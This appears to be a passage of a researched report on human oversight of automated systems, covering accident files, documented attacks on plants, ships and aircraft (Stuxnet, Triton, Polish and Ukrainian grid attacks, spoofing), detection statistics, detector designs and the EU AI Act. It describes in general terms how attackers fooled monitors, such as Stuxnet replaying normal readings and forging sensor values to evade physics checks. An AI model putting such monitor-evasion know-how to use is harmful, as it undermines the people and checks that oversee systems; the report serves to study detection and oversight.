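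The best opportunity to notice the danger came before the flight. According to the BEA's final report, doctors had treated the co-pilot for serious mental illness in the preceding weeks, but neither they nor the co-pilot told the airline or the aviation authority. The BEA cited unclear rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and pilots' fear of losing their licence and income. It recommended clearer rules for doctors and more support for pilots who become unfit to fly. Most people with a mental illness are no danger to anyone, and harsh screening could lead more pilots to hide their symptoms.

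Full manual control would have changed nothing. Full autonomy would have removed this danger but made the aircraft dependent on whoever could alter its software or send it commands, including people on the ground whom nobody on board could see.

Within days, Europe's aviation regulator recommended having a second person in the cockpit as a form of supervision. The following year it relaxed the advice and let airlines assess the risk themselves. A more limited form of automation might work better. A system like the one that pulls F-16s away from the ground could prevent collisions with terrain and otherwise leave pilots in control. To stop a malicious pilot, however, the system would have to be one the pilot couldn't switch off, and the 737 MAX crews needed to switch theirs off when its software was wrong.

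### Why accident files cannot give rates

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew handled the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. Investigators studied that flight only because the aircraft crashed the next day. If engineers had replaced the sensor overnight, the only record of the crew's recovery would have been a vague entry in a maintenance log.

Lapses that do no harm also go unrecorded. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Nobody was crossing, so nothing happened. Most rescues by machines go unrecorded too, such as when a car brakes for a pedestrian and then drives on. The 13 F-16 pilots whom Hobbs and Li credit automation with saving are an exception.

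Statistics on the causes of accidents are easy to misread. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB directly linked the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 to human error. That is a good reason to try to prevent such errors, but people did nearly all the driving, and the figure does not include the crashes they avoided.

Suppose investigators have files on 30 airline accidents from a million flights. In 20 of them, the crew caused the accident. In the other 10, a machine failed and the crew did not recover. Investigators could reasonably find some human failure in all 30. These numbers are invented, but they fit two very different situations:

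| | Crews rarely save the aircraft | Crews usually save the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous machine failures | 10 | 1,000 |
| Successful rescues by the crew | 0 | 990 |
| Accidents that crews cause | 20 | 20 |
| Accidents in the files | 30 | 30 |
| Accidents with the same machines and no crew | 10 | 1,000 |

Removing the crew prevents two thirds of the accidents in one case and multiplies them more than thirtyfold in the other, but the accident files would look the same in both. To tell the cases apart, someone has to count the rescues, for example by searching recorder data from ordinary flights for moments when a crew corrected the automation. Even that would miss rescues in which the pilot never followed a bad suggestion.

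Hindsight also distorts accident findings. Officers see many unexpected lights on voyages that end safely, so the red lights off Nantucket may have seemed a less obvious warning at the time than they do in a table that ends with a grounding. Investigators' judgements about what an attentive person would have noticed are informed estimates, and they tend to be more reliable when tests support them, as the visibility and braking tests did in Tempe.

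Accident investigation files are much better at showing how a failure can happen than how often it does. A single grounding is enough to prove that two position checks can share an error, and engineers can look for that flaw in other ships without knowing how common it is.

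## Recorded attacks on plants, ships and aircraft

Accident files rarely involve an attacker, but over the past 25 years a few attacks on physical equipment have become public in enough detail to show who noticed what and when. The detection times below start when the attacker's changes first affected the equipment, not when the attacker broke in.

### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. The plant had thousands of centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning gas at very high speed, and staff monitored them from a control room.

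An early version of Stuxnet, in circulation by November 2007, closed valves to raise the gas pressure while showing operators a repeating 21-second recording of normal readings. A later version, which began spreading in June 2009, changed the speed of the rotors for less than an hour at a time, weeks apart, while the screens kept showing the usual speed. The intruder in the pump example used the same method, so checking the screens more often would not have helped operators in any of these attacks.

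The staff had evidence besides what their screens showed, because centrifuges were breaking. Analysts who studied international inspectors' reports estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. But these centrifuges were an old design that often broke anyway, so ordinary faults could have explained the failures. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analysed the code, suggested that people in the centrifuge hall could also have heard the rotors change speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

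A Belarusian antivirus company found the software in June 2010, while looking into why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. Other researchers took several more months to work out that it targeted centrifuges. The damage therefore went unexplained for about a year, or closer to three if the early version did harm in 2007. How much the plant's own staff had worked out by then is not public.

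### A refinery shutdown that looked like a fault

In 2017 attackers tampered with the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Safety controllers are separate from the equipment that runs a plant. They do nothing until conditions become dangerous, then shut the process down automatically. The attackers' software, known as Triton, could rewrite the controllers' code.

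Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) dates the break-in to May 2017 or earlier. On 2 June the attackers accidentally tripped one safety controller, which stopped the refinery for a week. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the attackers kept their access for another 63 days, until six controllers tripped on the evening of 4 August and shut the plant down again.

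When that happened, control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or out in the plant, according to E&E News. Their screens were accurate, unlike those at Natanz. The process was running normally, and the attackers had altered only the code in the safety controllers, which the screens did not show. Each controller has several processors that compare their copies of the code, and when the copies did not match, the controllers shut the plant down before any person had reacted.

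Tampering with a safety device can go unnoticed for years because it does no harm until the plant needs the device. People familiar with the investigation told E&E News that the attackers apparently had not meant to trip anything. Without their mistakes, the first sign of the tampering might have been an explosion or a toxic gas release that the controllers failed to prevent.

Accounts differ on who missed the signs in June. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown, said that the June inquiry covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). The signs included antivirus alerts about a password-stealing tool and logins to the engineers' workstations from the office network, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

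Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, replied that the plant had removed the processors and sent them to its laboratory, and that their memory cleared when they lost power. E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests at the plant. The laboratory could check only whether the parts worked, and it found no fault. That result should have raised suspicion, because if a device shuts down a refinery and then passes every test, the cause probably lies somewhere else.

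Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 signs that preceded the August shutdown and rates 14 of them as easy to perceive. It estimates that the plant could have understood the attack in less than ten days if someone had followed up the signs sooner. This seems optimistic, because the laboratory's analysts knew what they were looking for. Large plants produce odd logins and antivirus alerts all the time, and nobody has counted how many equally suspicious events occurred at this one in an ordinary three months.

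The plant suspected an attack and called in investigators after the August shutdown but not the June one, probably because six controllers had tripped instead of one. A single safety controller can easily break down by itself, but six tripping at once need a common cause. Thin staffing is a less likely explanation. CyberScoop reports that the June shutdown came on a Saturday evening with a skeleton crew, but the August shutdown also came during a weekend shift.

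### The same mistake in Poland

Eight years later, staff at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people also mistook an attack for an ordinary failure. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, gives an unusually precise timeline.

| Time | The intruder | The plant |
|---|---|---|
| From 18 December | Entered the plant's network and tried to log in to its firewall, without success | No recorded reaction |
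| 21 December, a Sunday | Searched the network for industrial equipment | No recorded reaction |
| 25 December | Connected to three controllers | No recorded reaction |
| 29 December, about 5:30 | Returned and began the attack | No recorded reaction |
| About 7:00 | Stopped the controllers and locked them with a password | A steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped |
| About 7:30 | Still active in the network | Staff began restoring the equipment |
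| About 10:10 | Left, after disabling the device used to get in | Recovery under way or complete |

The staff noticed and started repairs within half an hour of the turbine stopping, and no customer lost heat. Before that, the intruder had been in the network for 11 days, and nobody had reacted, even to the failed logins.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the staff reasonably assumed that one of them had made a mistake. They therefore had no reason to cut the plant off from outside, and the attacker could still reach the network during the more than two and a half hours they spent repairing controllers. Because they were treating the problem as a fault, they also used the quickest fix, which was to reset the controllers to factory settings and reload the programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the logs, and with them much of the evidence of the attack.

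The plant reported the stoppage to CERT Polska only for information. The agency suspected an attack because it knew of others on Polish energy sites the same day, and it took more than three months to confirm the suspicion. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router happened to run old software that kept its logs through a factory reset. If this plant had been the only target, the stoppage would probably still be recorded as a contractor's error.

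The attacks that day also targeted a much larger heat plant, with nearly half a million customers. The attacker tried to run software that destroys data, but the plant's security software blocked it, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). Suspicious activity at the plant had begun between March and May 2025, and the security software had flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords, but in late July the intruder still copied the database that holds all the organisation's accounts. CERT Polska could not establish for certain that the same attacker was behind the spring and December activity. The security software could block the December attack by itself, but its earlier alert was useful only if somebody followed it up.

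### Attacks in plain view

Some attackers make no effort to hide. On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company watched a cursor move across a screen by itself as attackers opened one circuit breaker after another. Each click cut off a substation. One operator tried to take back control, but the mouse did not respond, and then the attackers locked the operator out of the computer. The attackers hit three companies within about half an hour, and around 225,000 customers lost power.

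The operators saw within seconds that something was wrong. Breakers were being selected in a sensible order, which a broken mouse would not do, so the operators had no innocent explanation. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway recall getting messages the next day, Christmas Eve, that the companies suspected cyberattacks.

Fast detection did not prevent the blackout, because the attackers needed only minutes to open the breakers, but it did help with the recovery. Human operators were useful mainly after the attack. Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. For months afterwards, staff had to work many of the breakers manually because the attackers had disabled the remote-control equipment. A more heavily automated grid, with fewer people who knew how to run a substation by hand, might well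 have taken longer to restore.

The attackers had been in the companies' networks since about the spring. The companies recognised the attack within a day, but for at least half a year they had not noticed the attackers preparing it.

People often cite the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, as proof that an alert operator can stop an attack. According to the county sheriff, on 5 February 2021 an operator saw the cursor raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately set it back. Water plants use a little lye to control acidity, but water with that much would burn people.

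That account is now in doubt. In 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager called the episode a "non-event" and said the employee had probably changed the setting by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that an outside attack caused the incident. If the former manager is right, the operator corrected a mistake within minutes, but there was no attacker.

Even if the Oldsmar incident was an attack, the operator's speed probably mattered less than it seemed at the time. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Oldsmar* (2025), which treats the incident as an attack, reports that the plant had alarms for dangerous chemical levels and that the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply. In the harm formula, the damage per undetected hour would therefore have been almost zero for the first day. A working alarm, or a person who checked the plant a few times a day, would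 have been enough to prevent harm.

### Pumps and valves with nobody nearby

In early 2000 the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Its 142 pumping stations were linked by radio to a central computer. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the computer. The council had just finished installing the radio equipment, so its engineers suspected faulty installation and spent weeks checking and reinstalling it.

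A former employee of the installation company, whom the council had turned down for a job, was responsible. From February to 23 April 2000, this person sent false radio commands at least 46 times. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

An engineer recorded the radio traffic and by mid-March had found messages that no real pumping station had sent. The recordings provided an independent check because the attacker could suppress a station's alarms but could not send commands without leaving a trace in the radio traffic. The releases continued for about another month after this discovery, until police stopped the attacker's car and found a computer and a radio inside.

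Thin supervision probably lengthened this attack, because a person at every pumping station would have seen pumps stopping for no reason. But the engineers knew early on that the system was failing, and they spent most of the time before mid-March looking for a fault, as people at the Saudi and Polish plants did. Extra staff might also have assumed that a fault was the cause.

On 7 April 2025, attackers fully opened a valve at the Lake Risevatnet dam, near Svelgen on Norway's west coast. *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (Adomaitis and Fouché, 2025) reports that water flowed out at 500 litres a second for four hours before anyone detected and stopped it. The owner found the open valve and told the authorities on 10 April, according to *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (ThaiCERT, 2025).

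About 7 million litres of water escaped in four hours. This did no harm because the riverbed can carry 20,000 litres a second, according to Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack*. The same delay at a larger dam with people downstream could have killed someone. An automatic alert to the owner's phone when a valve moved unexpectedly would presumably have cut the delay to minutes and cost very little.

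These attackers posted a three-minute video of the dam's control panel, bearing the mark of a pro-Russian group, on the messaging service Telegram, according to Fortune (2026). Norway's security service blames Russia, and the Russian embassy in Oslo called the accusation unfounded. The attackers apparently wanted publicity and were not trying to stay hidden for long, so the four hours are weak evidence of how long a quiet intruder could have kept control.

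In December 2024 an attacker raised the pump pressure at a small Danish waterworks near Køge until pipes burst, and some households lost water for several hours. Denmark's authorities blamed Russia a year later. The time taken to detect the false setting does not seem to be public, but customers soon complain about a burst main even if no one is monitoring the pumps.

The Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 also reached at least 30 wind and solar farms, through the normally unstaffed substations that connect them to the grid. At some substations the attacker had changed computer settings as early as 8 December, three weeks before doing any damage, and no one reacted. The destruction was much easier to notice because it knocked out the controllers that report to the grid operators, who lost contact with the sites, although the farms went on producing electricity.

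The harm was small compared with the access the attackers had gained. A senior minister said that the day's attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout, according to The Record. The farms were only part of what was attacked that day, and CERT Polska found that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped generating.

### False positions at sea and in the air

Since 2023, false satellite signals (spoofing) have become a routine hazard for ships and aircraft near several conflict zones. Spoofing is therefore the only kind of attack on this list that crews encounter often enough to become familiar with. The senders are mostly trying to mislead drones and missiles, so passing airliners and container ships are usually not the intended targets.

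OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, counted about 300 affected flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Crews described clocks jumping, map displays shifting and false terrain warnings at cruising height. Some crews got into the habit of ignoring or switching off the terrain warning, as the airline pilots in the simulator had done.

In September 2023, an Embraer Legacy 650 business jet was flying from Europe to Dubai. The pilots' first clue that something was wrong came in Baghdad's airspace, when the autopilot began turning left and right for no obvious reason. The flight computer did not display error messages about its satellite position until a couple of minutes later. By then, both satellite receivers and the pilots' tablets had failed, and the aircraft appeared to be about 80 nautical miles off its route. The pilots asked air traffic control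 to guide them by radar and narrowly avoided entering Iranian airspace without permission.

The jet's inertial navigation, which tracks movement with its own sensors, should have provided an independent check, but it had also failed. On many aircraft, this system corrects itself using the satellite position, so one false signal could corrupt both. Ground radar did not depend on the false signal. With nobody on board, the aircraft would have needed software that could detect that its calculated position was unreliable and a link to a controller who could supply another.

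The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals off Jeddah on 10 May 2025. The day before, a British maritime warning centre had passed on several reports of satellite interference lasting hours in the Red Sea, according to gCaptain (2025). Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's broadcast position then jumped around, at one point to about 80 kilometres inland. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Windward, a shipping data analysis company, named spoofing as the likely cause within three days of the grounding.

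Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* (2025) reports that the ship's owner had not confirmed this. It explains that false positions can mislead officers who rely on an electronic chart, without causing any visible error. That explanation does not fit the recorded track well, because no officer would believe that the ship was 80 kilometres inland. Perhaps smaller errors came first, or perhaps the officers knew that the position was false but had trouble finding the true one so close to the reefs. No published account gives the time they noticed, so the grounding is poor evidence about detection times. It does suggest that officers may notice a false position too late, or that noticing it may not be enough to prevent a grounding.

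Large jumps are easier to recognise than slow drift. Windward found that the jumps in ships' positions averaged 6,300 kilometres in early 2025, up from 600 a few months before. Officers will immediately distrust a position in another ocean, even if they cannot tell where they are. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, which was not attacked, missed a drift of about half a mile an hour for well over a day. An attacker who wanted to put a particular ship on a reef would therefore do better to imitate that drift than to cause a large jump.

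Frequent interference may keep crews alert, as the planted test failures did in the laboratory, and crews may relax when it becomes rarer. In September 2025, MSCIO (2025), the EU naval force's reporting centre for merchant ships, noted that reports of interference had fallen for three weeks and urged ships' masters not to trust the low numbers.

### Does less attention mean later detection?

The table compares the cases. It leaves out Oldsmar, because that may not have been an attack, and the Danish waterworks and the larger Polish heat plant, because nobody has published enough detail about detection in those two cases.

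| Case | Who was watching | Were the displays truthful? | Attacker's apparent aim | Time to notice something wrong | Time to recognise tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Control-room staff | No | Hidden damage | Unknown | About a year or more |
| Saudi refinery | Weekend shift | Yes, but they did not cover the altered devices | Hidden access | At once, when the refinery stopped | About two months |
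| Smaller Polish heat plant | Staff and contractors | Not reported | Disruption | Half an hour at most | Months, by an outside agency |
| Ukrainian grid | Control-room staff | Yes | Disruption | Seconds | About a day |
| Maroochy | A few people for 142 stations | Partly, since some alarms were missing | Disruption | Not recorded, but early on | Several weeks |
| Norwegian dam | Apparently nobody | Not reported | Publicity | Four hours | Three days at most |
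| Polish wind and solar farms | Nobody on site, grid operators at a distance | The connection failed | Disruption | Probably minutes | Not reported |
| Embraer jet | Pilots | No | Probably other targets | Minutes | Not reported |
| *MSC Antonia* | Ship's officers | Probably not | Probably other targets | Not reported | Three days, by outside analysts |

People took longest to recognise the tampering at Natanz, the smaller Polish heat plant and the Saudi refinery, all of which had staff on duty. Detection was quicker at the dam and the wind farms, which received less attention. These cases do not show that watching is harmful or useless, because they differ in much more than staffing.

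An attacker has a reason to forge a display only if somebody reads it. Natanz was important enough to have a staffed control room, and that importance also attracted an attacker with the skill and patience to deceive its operators. Small unattended sites attract groups that want footage to post on Telegram. Staffing, the accuracy of the displays and the attacker's aim therefore vary together, and nine cases are too few to separate their effects.

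The closest to a fair comparison is between sites hit in the Polish attacks, which happened on the same date and were all meant to disrupt. Grid operators probably learned of trouble at the unstaffed substations about as quickly as the heat plant's staff did, because equipment stopped working in both places. Repair was faster at the heat plant because staff were on site with backups half an hour after the turbine stopped, while someone had to travel to an empty substation to deal with a damaged controller.

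The visibility of an attack's effects explains the detection delays better than staffing does. Moving cursors, stopped turbines and dead connections alerted people within minutes, whether or not anyone was on site. At Natanz and the refinery, the tampering did not show on the screens, so watching them more closely would have helped little. This fits the detection model, in which frequent checks don't help if each has no chance of revealing anything. The dam is an intermediate case. Its open valve was obvious to anyone who looked, but nobody looked for four hours, which makes it the clearest example here of inattention causing a delay.

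Attention also seems to help people notice a fault more than it helps them recognise an attack. At the refinery, in Maroochy and at the smaller Polish plant, people knew almost immediately that equipment had failed, but for several weeks to several months they either did not know why or had the wrong explanation. A second piece of evidence, such as five more controllers, a recording of the radio traffic or news of attacks elsewhere, finally changed their minds or an outside agency's. Even an alert operator alone at one site often cannot get such evidence. Havtil, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, asks oil and gas companies to report faults and irregularities that may be linked to an attack, so that one organisation can compare them across the industry.

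Attackers can also choose times when they are less likely to be noticed. The Polish intruder searched the heat plant's network on a Sunday, connected to its controllers on Christmas Day and attacked before dawn in a holiday week. But the activity at the larger plant in the spring was mostly during business hours, when a stranger's logins look more like everyone else's. An extra night watch would help against the first approach but do little against the second.

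Someone eventually discovered each of these attacks, often by chance. Triton was discovered because its operators made mistakes, Stuxnet because a customer's computers kept restarting, and the attack on the smaller Polish plant because other sites were hit on the same morning. Norway's police are investigating a second incident similar to the one at the dam, according to Havtil, but had not disclosed what it was when they announced it in August 2025. Any table of attacks omits those that no one has discovered, which are probably most common where no one is looking for them.

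This gap can make watched sites look slower to detect attacks than unwatched ones. As an invented example, suppose attackers tamper with ten watched sites and ten unwatched ones. In each group, five attacks cause obvious damage and come to light after 2 days. People at the watched sites find the other five after 60 days, but nobody ever finds the other five at the unwatched sites. The average recorded detection time would then be 31 days for the watched sites and 2 days for the unwatched ones, even though watching uncovered five attacks that would otherwise have gone on indefinitely.

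## Detection statistics and automatic detectors

Security companies and training organisations publish yearly figures that cover far more attacks than the few known in detail, though these figures also leave out intrusions nobody has found.

### Two weeks in an office network

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for paying clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median time that intruders went undetected at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In 2015 the median was 146 days, according to the news site Fixed Intel. Mandiant counts from when the attacker gets in, so by this measure the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant went undetected for 11 days, not half an hour.

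Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outsider in 34%, and heard from the attacker in 14%. The median time to detection was 9 days when organisations found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders reported it. Staff may catch the careless intruders and leave the careful ones for outsiders to find, so the difference doesn't prove that in-house monitoring shortens detection by 16 days.

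Ransomware gangs, which lock an organisation's files and demand payment, eventually have to reveal themselves to the victim. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the gang. Spies try to stay hidden, and the median time before their intrusions were discovered was 122 days. Intrusions using one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. An attacker who wants to damage a plant secretly, as at Natanz, is more like a spy than a ransomware gang.

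The median can therefore change even if defenders get no better or worse at detecting intrusions. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024, and the company thinks such cases largely explain the rise to 14 days. The growth of ransomware may likewise explain part of the fall since 2015.

Mandiant's cases skew towards intrusions that looked serious, since those are the ones organisations mostly pay to have investigated. *M-Trends 2026* lists technology companies (17%) and financial companies (14.6%) as the most frequent targets (Kutscher, 2026), so its figures mainly describe office networks. Some start dates are also uncertain, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days and lose the record of how an intruder got in if the intrusion goes unnoticed for longer.

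### Industrial equipment

The best-known figures for equipment that controls physical processes come from a yearly survey by the SANS Institute, which sells security training. Respondents themselves report the time from compromise to detection. The table combines figures from SecurityWeek's *Organizations Faster at Detecting OT Incidents, but Response Still Lacking* (2024), Christopher's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), and Zorz's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026).

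| Survey | Respondents | Had an incident in the past year | Detection within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 530 | Not given | About 60% |
| 2025 | 330 | 22% | 49% |
| 2026 | 696 | 34% | 41% |

SANS describes 2026 as the first slowdown since it began tracking detection, down from more than half of incidents in each of the two previous years. But the 2025 report gives 49%, and SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) gave "nearly half". Excluding the 13% of incidents with an unknown detection time would raise the 2025 figure to 56%, which may explain "more than half". If the 2026 figure still includes such incidents, part of the slowdown is an artefact of comparing figures calculated differently.

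The samples are also small, with about 73 respondents who had had an incident in 2025 and about 237 in 2026, so an 8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The surveys are better evidence that organisations take more than a day to notice roughly half of the incidents they know about. In 2025, 17% of incidents took more than a month to notice.

The detection times of a day or two for plants and two weeks for offices are not directly comparable, because the survey includes incidents too minor for anyone to hire Mandiant to investigate. Plants may also miss a great deal, since only 13% of respondents in 2026 said they could see every stage of an attack across their office and industrial systems (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). Robert Lee, an industrial security specialist, writes in Christopher's report that people who look more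 find more, so better detection could explain some of the rise in reported incidents.

Detection software built for industrial equipment caught 38% of the incidents in 2026, more than any other method. Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) repeats this finding on a page that also advertises its security products. Claroty sponsored the survey, so it would be useful to confirm the result elsewhere.

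### What detectors look for

Some detectors look for signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. At the pump, such a detector might recognise a malformed command that an intruder had used elsewhere. It can identify the attack when it finds a match, but it will probably miss a method that nobody has recorded. Versions that use machine learning need training examples of attacks, which few plants can supply.

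Other detectors learn what normal network traffic looks like. This works well for industrial controllers because they send the same few messages repeatedly. Such a detector would flag an unfamiliar computer that contacts a pump controller on a Sunday, but it would also raise a false alarm over a contractor's new laptop.

A third method checks readings against the physics of the process. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, give the example of a water tank whose inlet valve should never be open when the tank is full. Software can learn such rules from records of normal operation and raise an alarm when the plant breaks one. The check doesn't depend on how the attacker got in. If an intruder runs the pump at full speed and replays an old pressure reading, the flow and pressure will no longer match, so the intruder has to forge the flow reading as well to avoid an alarm.

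Physics checks can detect an attack only after the attacker disturbs the process, so they would have found nothing at the Saudi refinery before it shut down. Traffic monitoring can catch an intruder earlier, but it does not easily reveal what the intruder intends to do.

Most of these detectors alert a person instead of acting. In office networks there is a good case for an automatic response, because attackers can act faster than anyone can read an alert. Mandiant reports that criminals who break in now hand their access to a second group in a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. In a plant, however, Lamberts and colleagues warn that blocking suspicious traffic may do more harm than the suspected attack. For example, a blocked message might be the command that stops a pump.

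### A test on a small water plant

Researchers often test detectors on data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) describes the data, which cover 51 sensors and devices, recorded every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers launched 36 attacks over the other four.

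*INVARLLM* (2024) tested physics rules extracted with the help of a large language model. The rules detected 29 of the 36 attacks (81%), with no false alarms in the final count. In that count, each attack or alarm episode is one case, and alarms just after an attack ends are not considered false. The overall false-alarm rate was 4.1% when each reading was counted separately, before any corrections. At one reading a second, that rate would mean about an hour of false alarms a day, though a plant that had not just been attacked would probably have fewer.

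Other physics rules have caught far fewer of the same attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues in which rules derived from past data flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. Such rules can't detect an attack on a stage of the plant that has no sensors, or one that keeps every change within the normal noise.

These gaps greatly affect detection time in the model. In the earlier example, where the detector could catch nine in ten attacks and an operator looked once an hour, the mean detection time was 47 minutes. It rises to 73 minutes if the detector can catch only 29 in 36 attacks, and to nearly three hours if it can catch only 16 in 36.

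Attacks may be even harder to detect in real plants. Lamberts and colleagues reviewed 609 papers on industrial detectors and found that researchers tested each detector on only 1.3 datasets on average. A detector that does well on 36 known attacks in one small plant may have been tuned to those attacks, and operators of real plants rarely share the data needed for a tougher test.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports that physics-based detectors run on SWaT during live attacks raised no false alarms in normal operation. This count excludes alarms from motorised valves that sometimes failed, because the detectors could not tell a failing valve from an attack. Excluding them is fair, since something really was wrong, but the operator still has to work out the cause.

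Operators may not need to know the cause of a problem at once. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes a small pilot in which two nuclear operators faced false displays in a simulator. They followed their emergency procedures and, together with the plant's automatic protection, kept the core cooled. They explained that they normally wait until the plant is stable before diagnosing the cause.

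### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one reading in 100,000 comes from an attack, and the detector flags 99% of attack readings and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would then come from an attack.

| | Expected alarms | Expected readings without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
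| 1 attack reading | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 99,999 normal readings | 1,000 | 98,999 |

There are about 1,000 false alarms for each true one, so when an alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is about 0.1%. At one reading a second, a false alarm would come about every 100 seconds.

In general, if a share r of readings comes from attacks, and the detector flags a share d of attack readings and a share f of normal ones, the proportion of alarms that are real is

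dr / (dr + f(1 − r))

Raising the detection rate d from 99% to 100% barely changes the share of alarms that are real. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate f from 1% to about 0.001%.

One way to do this is to wait for several suspicious readings in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut false alarms to one in a million and still catch 97% of attacks that last that long. True alarms would then outnumber false ones by about ten to one. But errors in a real plant are not independent. A sticking valve or a drifting sensor can produce suspicious readings for hours, so waiting for three would remove few of the false alarms it causes.

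Test results can hide this problem because attacks are so frequent in the test data. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) describes a detector called MAD-GAN that flagged 95% of the attack readings in the SWaT data. About 70% of the readings it flagged were attacks, but those data contain nine attacks a day. If attackers struck once a year and nothing else changed, MAD-GAN would wrongly flag roughly 1,400 readings for each one it flagged correctly.

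### The people who answer the alarms

Large organisations send their alarms to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which ones matter. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, argue that these centres need automation because of the number and complexity of alerts, but that more of it makes analysts more likely to rely on it too much and stop looking for other evidence. The problem Bainbridge described in control rooms therefore also arises among people who monitor the software that monitors the plant. A third of organisations in the 2026 SANS survey were using AI or other automation to make up for staff shortages.

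*Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security* (Cain, 2016) tested whether a better detector makes people check less. In the experiment, 101 psychology students searched a list of network events for attacks, with alerts from a simulated detector. They could click on any event to see more detail. The detector missed 2.75% of the attacks for about half the students and 40% for the others. Everyone knew roughly how reliable their detector was.

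Students with the better detector clicked 188 times on average, and those with the worse one clicked 397 times. Cain treats less clicking as complacency, but it may have been sensible, because the better detector missed about one fifteenth as many attacks and so left much less to find. Under the earlier formula for the ideal rate of looking, a fifteenfold drop in undetected attacks would justify looking about a quarter as often, but these students looked about half as often. This is only a rough check because the formula describes a different task, but it provides no evidence that they looked too little.

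Trust did not explain the difference. Students with the better detector reported less trust in it, the opposite of what Cain expected. Cain suggests that they spent too little time on the task to form an opinion, or that novices did not understand which part of the system was the detector. The experiment is decent evidence that people check a reliable detector less. It is weak evidence about whether professional analysts check too little, because the participants were students and missing an attack had no consequences for them.

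After an alarm, someone may have to run the plant without its usual computers. Zorz reports that 15% of the practitioners in the 2026 survey were confident they could do this safely for more than 48 hours, while 40% did not know. Every security chief in a smaller, separate sample expected the plant to keep running. The practitioners are probably the better guide, because they would have to run it.

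### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, override its output and stop it. Under the law, they should also stay aware of automation bias. The Act covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but cars and aircraft mostly come under separate rules.

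The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of this duty for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for those systems, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even on the original timetable, the duty would have applied for only four months, too short a time to judge its effect on accidents or attacks.

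Article 14's provision on automation bias may not work, since a warning alone did not prevent the bias in the space-capsule experiments. The article also sets no limit on how long a fault or an attack may go unnoticed, so a company could give an operator a clear screen and a stop button without ensuring that the operator checks the screen often enough.

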